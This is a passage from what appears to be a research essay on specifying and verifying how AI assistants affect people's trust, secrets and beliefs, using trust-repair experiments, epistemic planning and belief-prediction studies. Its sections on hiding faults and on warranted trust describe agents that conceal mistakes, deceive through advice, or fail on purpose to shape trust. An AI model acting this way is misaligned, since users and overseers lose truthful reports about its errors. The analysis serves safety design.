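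The figure of ten is only an illustration, because these surveys measured what people said about news, which doesn't translate directly into a weight for a betrayal. The surveys suggest that a fixed weight is too simple. Someone who already distrusts an assistant may attribute its good acts to luck. If the mother gives each good act half its normal weight, she needs 380 instead of 190.

### When no new evidence arrives

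All these recovery times hold only if the observer keeps seeing what the agent does. Suppose a good purchase saves the mother time worth £3, and a bad one costs her £7. She then expects to gain from relying on the assistant only if her trust is above 7/(7 + 3), or 0.7.

If the betrayal counts as one bad act, her trust falls to 0.905, she keeps using the assistant, and her trust recovers. If it counts as ten, her trust falls to 0.63, and she has reason to stop. Seven good acts would bring her trust back above 0.7, but once she stops there are no new acts to count, so it stays at 0.63 even if the assistant would never make another mistake.

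In the household example, she checks the purchases instead of giving up. Checking takes time, but it shows her what the assistant would buy, so her trust can slowly recover. Her trust can also recover if she gives the assistant smaller jobs. If a mistake over printer paper costs only £1, relying on the assistant is worthwhile at any trust above 0.25.

When trust recovers slowly, the specification should set a deadline for its recovery. It could require a 95 per cent chance that the mother's trust is back above 0.7 within ten acts that she observes, and limit the losses in the meantime. This deadline doesn't help after a complete break, because she no longer observes any acts, so the specification should treat such a break as irreversible and limit the probability that it ever happens. It should also require a source of evidence that remains available after a betrayal, such as a mode in which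 the assistant only makes suggestions, or a public record of its performance.

The specification should require only that the evidence is available to anyone who wants to see it. If it also required that people keep using the assistant, the assistant could comply by making itself hard to cancel.

To check either requirement, a verifier needs a world model that includes each observer's level of trust, the level at which she stops relying on the agent, and what she can still see after she stops.

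### Experiments on repair

Schweitzer and colleagues studied how trust recovers with 262 people, almost all aged 19 to 22, who played a seven-round game. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then chose how much to return. The researchers had fixed the partner's choices in advance, so that the partner would return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round.

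Half the participants also received messages before the first two rounds that falsely promised to return $12. Before the third round, some participants received an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, or both.

Trust recovered well among people who had lost money but had not received false messages. False messages lowered the estimated long-run chance of passing by 37 percentage points among people who received no later promise or apology. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers after deception. But the long-run figure comes from extending a fitted curve, and participants had seen only three fair returns when they chose in round six. In the counting model, a betrayal with a larger weight would also leave a gap after three good acts, and later good acts would close it. The experiment therefore can't distinguish permanent damage from slow recovery.

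A promise worked quickly if the partner had not lied before, raising the chance of passing in the third round by 58 percentage points. The increase was only about 7 points if the partner had lied. The promise had no significant long-run effect in either case, and the apology had no significant effect at all.

Even participants who kept their $6 learned what the partner would have returned, so the design also prevented a complete break in the relationship. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes trust easier to recover, because a betrayal outside the laboratory may end the relationship and make later good behaviour harder to see.

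Apologies have repaired trust better in some experiments with robots. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot helped people with construction tasks. Average trust was 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully and 57.0 after it failed. When the robot apologised and showed a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44 per cent of the loss. After a failure in another task, the same kind of apology recovered 38 per cent. These figures compare trust before and after the apology, so they don't show how much would have returned without one.

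Other studies disagree about what a robot should say after it fails. *When Robots Say No* (2025) summarizes mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. In an experiment with repeated failures, none of the four fully restored trust, although trust may not have had time to recover between failures. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as failures accumulate, and breaking a promise reduces trust in a robot more than failing again after a simpler attempt at repair. A robot should therefore promise only what it can deliver.

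Correcting an error may not prevent a loss of trust in the person who made it. In an experiment with advisers, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) found that errors lowered people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to use the adviser again. Whether an AI assistant stepped in unprompted, only on request or not at all made no significant difference to the loss.

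People can also keep trusting an AI system because they don't find out about its errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI model. Some models always argued for the right answer, and others always for the wrong one. The questions were hard enough that people in an earlier check, choosing between two options, got only 47 per cent right.

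When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful models persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful ones 21 per cent. Without that feedback, consistently unhelpful models persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and helpful ones 38 per cent. Trust in the models tended to start high and fall only with evidence of mistakes. An observer may mistake bad advice for good, so a count of good and bad acts has to use what she thinks happened.

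### Robots that plan around trust

A robot can use a model of trust to decide what to do next. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner that treats a person's trust as a hidden variable, which the robot estimates from what the person does.

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a robot and a person clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. As the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in. The team gains 3 points if the robot moves the glass safely and loses 9 if the robot breaks it. If the person steps in, the score doesn't change. The researchers learned the model from data on 222 people, whose trust they measured on a scale from 1 to 7.

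With a robot that never failed, the planner that modelled trust moved the bottles first, because people let the robot handle them even when they trusted it little. It moved the glass only after building up trust, whereas a planner that ignored trust started with the glass. In an online test with 201 people, participants stepped in to save the glass 31 per cent less often with the planner that modelled trust. In a test with a real robot and 20 people, they did so 71 per cent less often.

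The model with the hidden trust variable predicted behaviour only slightly better than a model without it. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model fits the observed choices, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without, so the choices were about 20 times as probable under the model with trust. But that model has at least three more adjustable numbers, and a common correction subtracts one from the log-likelihood for each extra number, which would cancel almost the whole advantage.

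Average trust also didn't differ significantly between the two groups, although their behaviour did. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes have a larger effect on trust, which could have offset the more frequent interventions with the other planner. The experiments show that planning the order of tasks around people's reactions helps, but they give weaker evidence that a single number for trust explains those reactions.

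A formal specification can also include trust as a variable. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) combines a temporal-logic specification with a model in which a supervisor may take over from a robot she doesn't trust.

### The incentive to hide faults

A rule that protects trust gives an agent a reason to conceal its mistakes, because admitting them also lowers trust. Suppose the mother's trust is 0.95 when the assistant makes an ordinary mistake. If the assistant tells her, she counts it as one bad act and her trust falls to 0.905. If the assistant hides the mistake and she finds out, she counts it as ten and her trust falls to 0.63. If she never finds out, her trust stays at 0.95.

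Hiding the mistake gives higher expected trust whenever the chance of discovery is below (0.95 − 0.905)/(0.95 − 0.63), or one in seven using unrounded figures. Harsher punishment doesn't remove the problem, because even if discovery reduced her trust to zero, hiding would still give higher expected trust whenever the chance of discovery was below one in 21. The rule also gives the assistant a reason to avoid logs, audits and anything else that makes discovery more likely.

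Chen and colleagues' simulations contain a mild version of this. They gave the robot a 90 per cent chance of breaking the glass and compared a planner that maximised the team's score with one that maximised trust. The second planner went for the glass first, because trust was lowest at the start and the person was therefore most likely to step in and never see the robot fail. Its average team score was −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the first planner.

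A robot can also give bad advice without losing trust if nobody checks the advice. Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, simulated a card game in which a robot advises a player whether to accuse an opponent of cheating. The player's trust changes only if she makes an accusation, so if the opponent has cheated and she follows the robot's advice to stay silent, she loses no trust in it. When the robot was rewarded only for the team's results, it learned to give a distrustful player the opposite of the right advice, so that she would reject it and do what helped the team. The researchers warn that trust would collapse once a person discovered this. Their remedy adds trust to the reward, but this doesn't by itself distinguish honest advice from deception that the player never discovers.

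The experiments on repair strengthen the objection, because the most effective message may not be the true one. *When Robots Say No* describes a study in which the best explanation for a robot's failure was to blame outside factors. Schweitzer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a job candidate who faced an accusation over a tax return. An apology produced more trust than a denial when the candidate was accused of incompetence, but a denial produced more trust when the accusation was dishonesty. An agent that chose its words to restore trust would therefore blame outside factors for its own errors and deny being dishonest, even though dishonesty is what people most need to know about.

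### Warranted trust

One reply is that a specification should protect only warranted trust, trust that matches how the agent actually behaves. Suppose the assistant gets a proportion 0.9 of purchases right, but the mother's trust is 0.95. Admitting a mistake lowers her trust to 0.905, which reduces the gap between her trust and the assistant's accuracy from 0.05 to 0.005. Concealing the mistake leaves the gap at 0.05. A rule that limits the gap therefore favours admitting the mistake, which a rule against lowering trust would penalise.

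In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that trust in AI systems that supply people with knowledge should depend on properties people can verify: demonstrable competence, falsifiability, and good conduct in handling knowledge. This matters because flattery, the tactic most strongly associated with success in Jones and colleagues' experiments, gives people no evidence that an adviser is right.

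A world model needs separate variables for the agent's actual reliability and the observer's trust to distinguish warranted trust from unwarranted trust. It needs this pair of variables for each kind of task, because an assistant may be excellent with calendars but poor with furniture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their single number for trust leaves out such differences.

Nobody knows an agent's exact reliability. If an assistant makes no mistakes in 100 independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so any level of trust between 0.97 and 1 is compatible with the evidence. The tests must also resemble real use, and the assistant must not be able to edit the results.

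A designer can compare the observer's trust with the trust she would have if she saw the whole record, which avoids the need to estimate reliability. The mother's trust is 0.95 because she has seen 18 good acts and no bad ones. If the assistant's log also contains a hidden mistake, the full record supports only 0.905, and the difference measures how much the concealment has inflated her trust. This comparison requires a model that includes acts nobody saw and predicts how the mother would count them. It also requires a complete log, which is hardest to ensure when an agent has a reason to hide something.

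Limiting the gap isn't enough, because an assistant that fails half the time and has a trust of 0.5 satisfies the rule. The specification also needs a minimum standard of performance. An agent could also close the gap by failing on purpose. In another of Chen and colleagues' simulations, the robot was likely to break the glass but could carry the bottles safely. If the person seemed too trusting, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that she would step in when it reached for the glass. That corrected her expectation about the glass by giving her a false one about the bottles. The robot couldn't speak, but an assistant that can talk could warn her instead.

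Greater accuracy doesn't always reduce trust. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) tested a planner that helps a person and a robot form accurate beliefs about each other's intentions and abilities. Both the team's performance and the person's trust improved.

Warranted trust can also explain why a hidden fault should count for more than an admitted one. If the mother discovers only one in ten of the faults an assistant hides, each one she finds indicates that it hid about ten. Counting it as ten is therefore accurate, and an assistant that persuaded her to count it as one would be deceiving her again.

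## World models that include what people believe

A verifier can compare the mother's trust with what the assistant's full record supports only if its world model includes her trust. It can protect the building firm's bid only if the model includes what a rival has learned. Designers can represent knowledge and belief in several ways. Richer representations cover more effects, but they take longer to verify and require more assumptions about how people think.

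### Logs and sets of possibilities

The simplest representation is a log of who has seen what. Each pair of observer and fact has an entry that changes from "no" to "yes" when the observer sees the fact and never changes back. The four-state model of the firm's web page contained a log with one observer and one fact. With 20 observers and 10 facts, the log has 200 entries and 2^200 possible states. But a rule about one observer and one fact concerns a single entry, so a verifier can often check the entries separately.

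A log shows when an assistant states a secret outright. It can also be used to count the readers of a hazardous method, or the good and bad acts that someone has observed. It doesn't record what people infer. If someone asks for two average salaries that together reveal what Ann earns, the log shows two permitted answers, and the entry for Ann's salary is still "no".

A world model can represent what observers infer by keeping, for each observer, the set of all situations that fit what she has seen. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, uses such sets to compute sequences of actions that lead to a chosen state of knowledge. In his main example, a father has to collect his daughter's birthday present from a post office, wrap it and bring it home. He can wrap it at either place, and both plans end with a wrapped present at home. But if he wraps it at home, his daughter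 might be there, see him and learn that he has it, so to keep the secret he has to wrap it at the post office.

The sets can also represent false beliefs if the model lets observers miss events. In Bolander's example, when the father phones one post office employee to ask about the present, another employee believes that nothing has happened, so she may wrongly believe that he still doesn't know where it is.

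Proving that an assistant can't leak a secret means showing that no sequence of its actions leads to a state in which an observer knows the secret. Planning means searching for such a sequence, so finding a plan proves that a leak is possible. Bolander reports that no algorithm can decide in general whether a plan exists, even with two agents and actions that change only what the agents know.

The problem becomes decidable if physical facts alone determine which actions are possible. The known upper bound on computing time is a tower of exponentials that gets one level taller for each level of nested knowledge in the goal. If the actions also leave the physical world unchanged, the memory required grows only polynomially. These results give designers a reason to keep the assistant's available actions independent of what anyone knows.

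A model that represents beliefs as sets of open possibilities can't record how likely a person thinks each one is. Suppose a father thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that his plumber overcharges, and later thinks the chance is 60 per cent. At both times he considers it possible that the plumber overcharges and possible that he doesn't, so the model shows no change. It therefore misses most persuasion.

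### Probabilities, and beliefs about beliefs

Assigning a probability to each situation lets the model represent persuasion, partial leaks and levels of trust, but it also makes the model much larger. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 situations, so a full description of one person's beliefs takes 1,023 continuous numbers. To keep the model smaller, designers can track only the claims that the specification names and round the probabilities. If they round to the nearest percentage point, the father's opinion of his plumber has 101 possible values, and his opinions of his plumber and electrician have 10,201 combinations.

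Rounding can hide gradual persuasion. If each message moves the father's belief by 0.4 points and the model rounds to the nearest point after every message, his belief never moves in the model, even though a hundred messages could move it by 40 points. The cautious choice is to round every change away from the starting point.

Some effects also depend on what people believe about each other's beliefs. If everyone at a meeting has heard about a resignation in confidence and an assistant mentions it, they each learn that the others know. Trust can also depend on beliefs about beliefs. The mother may forgive the assistant for buying the sofa if she thinks it believed she wanted one, but not if she thinks it knew she didn't.

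One way to represent such beliefs extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent can't see the state of the world directly, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states and uses those probabilities to choose actions. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) describes interactive POMDPs, in which the agent also assigns probabilities to what other agents believe, want and can do. Those agents' beliefs may include beliefs about others, and this nesting can continue without end, so the version that computers can handle limits it to a fixed number of levels.

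Even a few levels of nested reasoning about beliefs take a lot of computation. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) explains that inferring someone's beliefs from her actions requires an agent to work out how she plans, and planning its own actions requires it to work out how they will change her beliefs. If the agent considers ten possible models of the other person at each level, three levels give 1,000 combinations.

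An AI system with a detailed model of people's beliefs won't necessarily protect those beliefs. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) notes that agents may have preferences about what others believe, but that usually only the physical state matters to them. An agent that cares only about the physical state could use its model of people to manipulate them more effectively. The specification therefore has to refer to beliefs explicitly.

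Interactive POMDPs also commonly assume that no agent's actions directly change another agent's model (*Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs*, 2020). This is reasonable for people, whom an assistant influences through what they see and hear, but wrong when the assistant can edit another AI system's memory.

Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, reduce the computation needed by limiting how deeply beliefs about beliefs can be nested and by excluding statements that contain "or". They can then translate a problem about beliefs into an ordinary planning problem. A designer can state a preference that people have true beliefs, for example, or that Bob knows where an object is but Alice doesn't.

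The planner was tested on problems in which agents move around and make announcements, some of them false. In one problem with eight agents, it found a 4-step plan in 31 seconds when it only had to reach its goal. When it also had to favour true beliefs, it took 61 seconds and produced a 19-step plan. That plan satisfied 63 of the 128 preferences, and no plan could satisfy more than 64, because nobody can believe both a statement and its opposite. All the tests used a single level of belief, and the method scales poorly to deeper nesting, such as beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

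### The kitchen experiments

Klassen and colleagues tested a way to avoid some epistemic side effects without representing beliefs explicitly. In a simulated kitchen, a robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a person comes in to do her own task. The robot sees everything, but the person can't see inside closed cupboards and didn't see what the robot did.

The robot receives its usual reward r at each step. At the last step, it also receives a reward that depends on how well the person can expect to do:

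reward at the last step = α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × E[V(h, s)]

Here s is the state in which the robot leaves the kitchen, and h is the history of what the person has observed. V(h, s) is the total reward she can expect from then on. It depends on both because her choices depend on what she has observed, and the results of those choices depend on the actual state. The robot doesn't know exactly what she wants, so E averages over the possibilities. The weights α₁ and α₂ set the importance of the robot's task and of the person's expected reward, and γ discounts later rewards. The experiments set α₁ and γ to 1 and α₂ to 4.01.

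In experiments A, B and C, the cooking utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both, and may put them back in either cupboard. The person first looks for what she wants in the cupboard where it was before. In A she wants the dishes and in B the utensils, and in both experiments she tries the other cupboard if they aren't in the first. In C she wants the dishes, but the robot doesn't know that she never checks a second cupboard.

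In experiment D, the floor is wet. The person can't see that, but she can see a warning sign, which falls if the robot drives over it. In experiment E, the right-hand cupboard contains expired food that she doesn't know about. If the robot leaves the door open, she sees the food, eats it and falls ill.

Klassen and colleagues compared their method with a robot that received only its task reward, and with a robot that considered the person's prospects but assumed she could see everything. The table gives the reward the person lost in each case. She lost 1 for every action, 10 for slipping and 5 for illness.

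| Experiment | New method | Task reward only | Assumes she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: she wants the dishes | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| B: she wants the utensils | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C: she wants the dishes and checks one cupboard | 0 | −∞ (she can't finish) | 0 |
| D: wet floor | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| E: expired food | 0 | −8 | −8 |

With the new method, the robot put everything back where it had found it, drove round the sign and closed the cupboard. With only the task reward, it put everything in the corner cupboard because that was faster. When it assumed the person saw everything, it chose the right-hand cupboard, which was closer for her. It also knocked over the sign, because someone who can see that the floor is wet doesn't need a sign.

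The result depends on the weight α₂. The robot lost 4 by putting everything back. If it had left everything in the corner, the person would have lost 7 if she wanted the dishes and nothing if she wanted the utensils, an average of 3.5. With a weight of 1, the robot would have had no reason to accept a loss of 4 to prevent her loss of 3.5. With a weight of 4.01, her loss counts as about 14, which is more than the robot's 4.

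Experiment E shows a weakness of judging beliefs only by their consequences. The robot protects the person by keeping her ignorant of the food, and the simulation gives it no way to tell her that the food has expired. The same reward could favour deception. For example, it would favour putting a warning sign on a dry floor if the sign happened to steer her along a quicker route.

Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward penalises false beliefs only indirectly, when they lower the person's expected reward. Their model doesn't represent the person's beliefs explicitly, which makes it hard to describe a task whose purpose is to find something out. The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand, and the setting has one person, who acts only after the robot has finished. In reality, the robot's actions would affect many people with conflicting aims.

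In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, an earlier version of the work, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith propose that a robot could do without the handwritten policies by sampling goals the person might have and simulating how she would learn to pursue each one. The robot would need to know what she can observe, and the two must have equivalent actions available. The simulated person would also learn as a machine does, which may not be how the real person thinks.

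### Language models as predictors of belief

In 2023 Klassen and colleagues suggested that a sufficiently advanced language model might be able to predict what people would believe in a given situation. Tests published in 2026 show that current models do this poorly.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their opinions again. Six language models then predicted each person's final opinion from their first opinion, a description of them and the same comments.

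On a five-point scale, the average error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3, and newer or more capable models weren't always more accurate. The models predicted opinion changes too often, but made them too small. This error is dangerous for a verifier because it hides the few people whose opinions change a lot. The models also couldn't tell which comments people found convincing. The correlation between their rankings of the comments and the participants' rankings was between −0.04 and 0.02, where 0 means no relation.

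The models' predictions depended heavily on knowing a person's initial opinion. When the models had to guess it from age, education, personality and similar details, all six predicted final opinions that differed systematically from the real ones. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also found that models were bad at guessing initial opinions, with a correlation of 0.31 at best. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may build up over a long simulation, since each predicted opinion becomes the starting point for the next prediction.

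Changes in belief during conversations with a chatbot are somewhat easier to predict. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, and in some cases the model had been given a hidden aim, such as selling something. The best models' predictions of how far people's beliefs moved correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5. After any consistent bias is removed, the typical error at 0.5 is only about 13 per cent smaller than it would be if the average change were predicted for everybody, and at 0.3 it is about 5 per cent smaller.

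Shen and colleagues also tried existing methods for detecting manipulative language and found that the methods' scores didn't track how far beliefs moved. A verifier therefore can't use a manipulation detector in place of a model of belief.

Different models also make different mistakes. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether a reply would change the view in an online post. When the models took the role of the post's writer, their judgments agreed only slightly with what people had reported. Some models were too resistant to arguments and others too receptive.

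### People as sets of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and point out that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours instead. The verifier then has to show that the system meets the specification for every behaviour in the set. A behaviour may involve chance, but the modeller doesn't have to estimate which behaviour is most likely.

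Suppose the assistant gives the father false information about his plumber and later corrects it. The designer doesn't know how strongly the father will react, so the model allows the first message to multiply his odds, and the correction to divide them, by anything from 1 to 6. If he starts at 20 per cent, he could end anywhere between 4 and 60 per cent. The assistant's behaviour therefore fails a specification that requires him to end within 10 points of where he started.

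Evidence can narrow the range. If studies showed that people give a correction at least half the weight they gave the original message, and never more than the full weight, he would end between 20 and 38 per cent. That would still fail, but the designer would know that a second correction might be enough.

The guarantee depends on the set of human behaviours the designer includes. If the set contains everything a person could physically do, the verifier has to reject every action, because someone might respond even to "good morning" by smashing a window. If the set is too small, the proof doesn't cover everything a real person might do. A large set can also take a lot of computation to check. For ten people with five possible behaviours each, there are 9,765,625 combinations.

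To check that the bid stays secret, the verifier needs to consider only an observer who sees everything available to outsiders, forgets nothing and draws every possible conclusion. If this observer can't work out the bid, no less attentive observer can. Overestimating the other side can also help in planning. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes a form of interactive POMDP that takes less computation, and whose plans are more robust because it overestimates how well the other agent can see.

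In the kitchen, the person slipped because the robot made the same overestimate and assumed she could see the wet floor. When someone needs to know something, the cautious assumption is that she has learned as little as possible. Suppose an assistant pins up a note that says the boiler is leaking and gives the engineer's door code. The designer estimates that anyone in the house has a 60 to 90 per cent chance of reading it. The verifier should use 60 per cent when checking that the residents know about the leak, and 90 per cent when checking that a visitor doesn't learn the code.

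For persuasion, the model should give both a lower and an upper limit for the same belief. If it overestimates how much the father learns from accurate quotes, the verifier may classify him as well informed when he still trusts a plumber who overcharges him. If it underestimates the effect of a misleading message, the verifier may fail to detect that he has come to distrust an honest one. Both limits should be close to the belief that the full evidence supports. If the evidence supports 50 per cent and the specification allows 10 points either way, a range of 45 to 58 passes and a range of 45 to 75 fails.

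### Removing the incentive to influence people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an agent so that it gains nothing by influencing people. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example. The agent receives credit only for effects on its reward that don't pass through the delicate part.

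In Farquhar and colleagues' first example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. The short way then counts as blocked even after a push, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent will take the short way.

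They also simulated a recommendation system whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. An ordinary system gradually makes users' tastes more predictable. The researchers trained another system on what users would have clicked if their tastes had developed without its influence. Tastes then drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, though they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

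The main limit of the method is that an agent with no reason to change people's beliefs may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, and they accept that stability is hard to prove. Secrets aren't stable in this sense, because one accidental disclosure is enough to do harm. The method suits trust better. If the mother's trust is treated as delicate, the assistant has no incentive to keep it by hiding a mistake.

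It also removes incentives that designers want. A tutor is supposed to change what a student believes, and a tutor that receives no credit for doing so has no reason to teach.

The method still requires a model of people. The designer has to decide which parts of the world are delicate, observe them at least partly, and estimate how they would have developed without the agent's influence. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the effects the method counts, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. A specification that limits how far beliefs may move also applies to unintended changes, which the verifier still has to predict.

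### A specification for each effect

The four effects need different specifications. In the templates below, T is the end of the period and p is the highest acceptable probability. The designer chooses the values of T, p and the other letters.

1. Leaked secret: compared with a world in which the assistant never had secret X, it adds at most p to the probability that, before T, the observers in group O could together guess X with a chance above c.
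2. Hazardous method: the probability is at most p that, at any date before T, more than n extra people anywhere can carry out method M, compared with a world in which no copy of the assistant discloses it.
3. Persuasion: for each listener, the probability is at most p that, at any time before T, her belief in claim C is more than d points from what it would be if she knew how the assistant had chosen what to tell her.
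4. Trust: after any act that lowers an observer's trust, the probability is at most p that her trust is still more than d from what the complete record supports once she has seen n further acts, or that she can't see n further acts before T.

The first template is a looser form of noninterference, since it allows some dependence on the secret. For the bid, O could be everyone outside the firm, T the closing date, c 5 per cent and p 1 per cent. For the lock, T should be the date by which the owners are likely to have replaced it, which may be decades away.

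The third template applies at every moment before T because people may act on a belief before it fades. It also sets a limit for each listener, since the average could be small despite a few large changes. But a per-listener limit allows more total harm as the number of listeners grows. With p at 1 per cent, an assistant that talks to a million people could mislead 10,000 of them and still comply. A widely used assistant therefore needs a smaller p or a limit on the total.

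The fourth template counts acts that the observer sees, because trust can't recover without evidence. The designer also has to add a minimum standard of performance.

### Testing a model of beliefs

Researchers can't observe someone's beliefs directly to check a model's account of them. They can ask the person, as Shen and colleagues did before and after each conversation, using a scale from 0 to 100. But asking about a belief can change it. The father may start to wonder whether his plumber overcharges only because a researcher asked him. To measure this effect, researchers can question only a random half of the participants and compare how the two halves behave.

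Behaviour also gives evidence of what people believe, though it reflects what they want as well. If the person in the kitchen opens the right-hand cupboard first, she probably thinks the dishes are there, but this inference assumes that she wants dishes.

A rival won't say whether it has read the firm's bid. The firm can hire someone to play the rival, give her everything a real rival could see, and measure how often she guesses the price. A real rival may guess it more often, so this rate is a minimum. The firm can also plant a false price and watch for a bid just below it. Such a bid suggests a leak, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

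Tests should measure the error for each person as well as the average across people. In Pohl and colleagues' study, GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference from people's real final opinions, 0.01 points, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its typical error for one person was 0.82 points, the second largest of the six models.

A designer can also use measured errors to set the verifier's limits. Suppose a model's predictions were within 25 points of the real change in 95 per cent of test conversations. If it predicts a change of 5 points for a similar conversation, the verifier can allow for anything from −20 to 30 and count the remaining 5 per cent as possible violations. That 5 per cent is too high if p is 1 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that violations happen less than 1 per cent of the time, a designer needs 299 independent tests with no violations,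 or about 3,000 to show that they happen less than once in a thousand times.

These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use, which they may not when an assistant chooses its own messages. Suppose a checker has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving each harmful message, independently of the others. If the assistant tries 100 versions of a harmful message, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. Designers should therefore test the model on messages an assistant has selected to pass the check, and repeat the tests as people get used to the assistant.

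The table compares the five representations, from the simplest to the richest. To cover hazardous methods fully, each also needs variables for what readers can do.

| Representation | What it records | What it can catch | Cost of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Who has seen which facts | Secrets stated outright, readers of a method, acts that affect trust | Low, since a verifier can often check entries separately |
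| Sets of possibilities | Which situations each observer can't rule out | Also secrets that people infer, and false beliefs about events they missed | Often exponential, and undecidable for some kinds of action |
| Probabilities | How likely each observer thinks each situation is | Also partial leaks, persuasion and loss of trust | Grows quickly with the number of claims, and can be undecidable without a deadline |
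| Nested beliefs | What observers believe about each other's beliefs | Also announcements of what everyone already knows, and trust that depends on apparent motives | Rises steeply with each level |
| Learned predictors | How people are likely to respond, estimated from data | Persuasion and loss of trust, but with large errors so far | Cheap to run, but testing gives statistical evidence instead of proof |

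## Stopping a disclosure before it happens

Until a message leaves the building firm's computers, the assistant can undo it completely by deleting it, because no outsider will have learned anything. Deleting a post is less certain to work, because a rival may already have read it. Engineers who build computers to survive crashes have long had to decide when it is safe to release something they can't take back.

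### Output that a computer can't take back

A computer that has to survive crashes saves regular copies of its state, called checkpoints, and returns to the latest one after a failure. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, point out that this doesn't undo the computer's effects on the outside world. For example, if a cash machine pays out £100, crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, its records show no withdrawal, but it can't recover the money from the customer.

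Before a system sends a message outside, it must make sure that it can recover the state from which it sent the message, whatever fails later. Engineers call this the output commit problem. The system saves that state, or a log from which to rebuild it, and holds the message until the save is complete, which delays every outgoing message.

*Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) illustrates the problem with a program that tosses a coin. The program shows the user "heads", crashes, returns to a checkpoint from before the toss, tosses again and shows "tails". Either answer would have been correct, but no correct run shows both. To prevent this, the program has to save the result of the toss before showing it. In tests with several real applications, saving results this way slowed the programs by at most 12 per cent.

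But saving the state doesn't make the output correct. If a bug has already corrupted a program's data, the save preserves the damage, and the program may fail again after it recovers. Lowell and colleagues found this problem in more than 90 per cent of application faults. An AI agent that read a malicious instruction before its last checkpoint has a similar problem, because the instruction is still in its saved state when it restarts. Solving the output commit problem keeps a system consistent with what it has already sent, but doesn't check whether a message reveals a secret.

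### Compensating for completed steps

Holding everything until a long job finishes can be impractical. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) studied database jobs that ran so long that they delayed shorter ones. They proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of smaller transactions so other work can run in between. The database then guarantees that either the whole sequence succeeds or compensating transactions make up for the part already done.

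Suppose an assistant books a flight and a hotel for the firm's director, then finds that no hire car is available and cancels both. The firm gets its money back, perhaps less a fee, but the hotel's staff still know that the director planned to be in town that week. Each step of a saga takes effect before the whole job is finished, which avoids the long wait but gives outsiders time to learn what the step reveals.

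*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) proposes compensation for transactions that a database completed correctly but that turn out to be mistakes for reasons outside the system. A leaked bid is often such a mistake, because the mail server sent the email exactly as the assistant instructed. Submitting a new price would be a compensating action.

### Holding back an agent's actions

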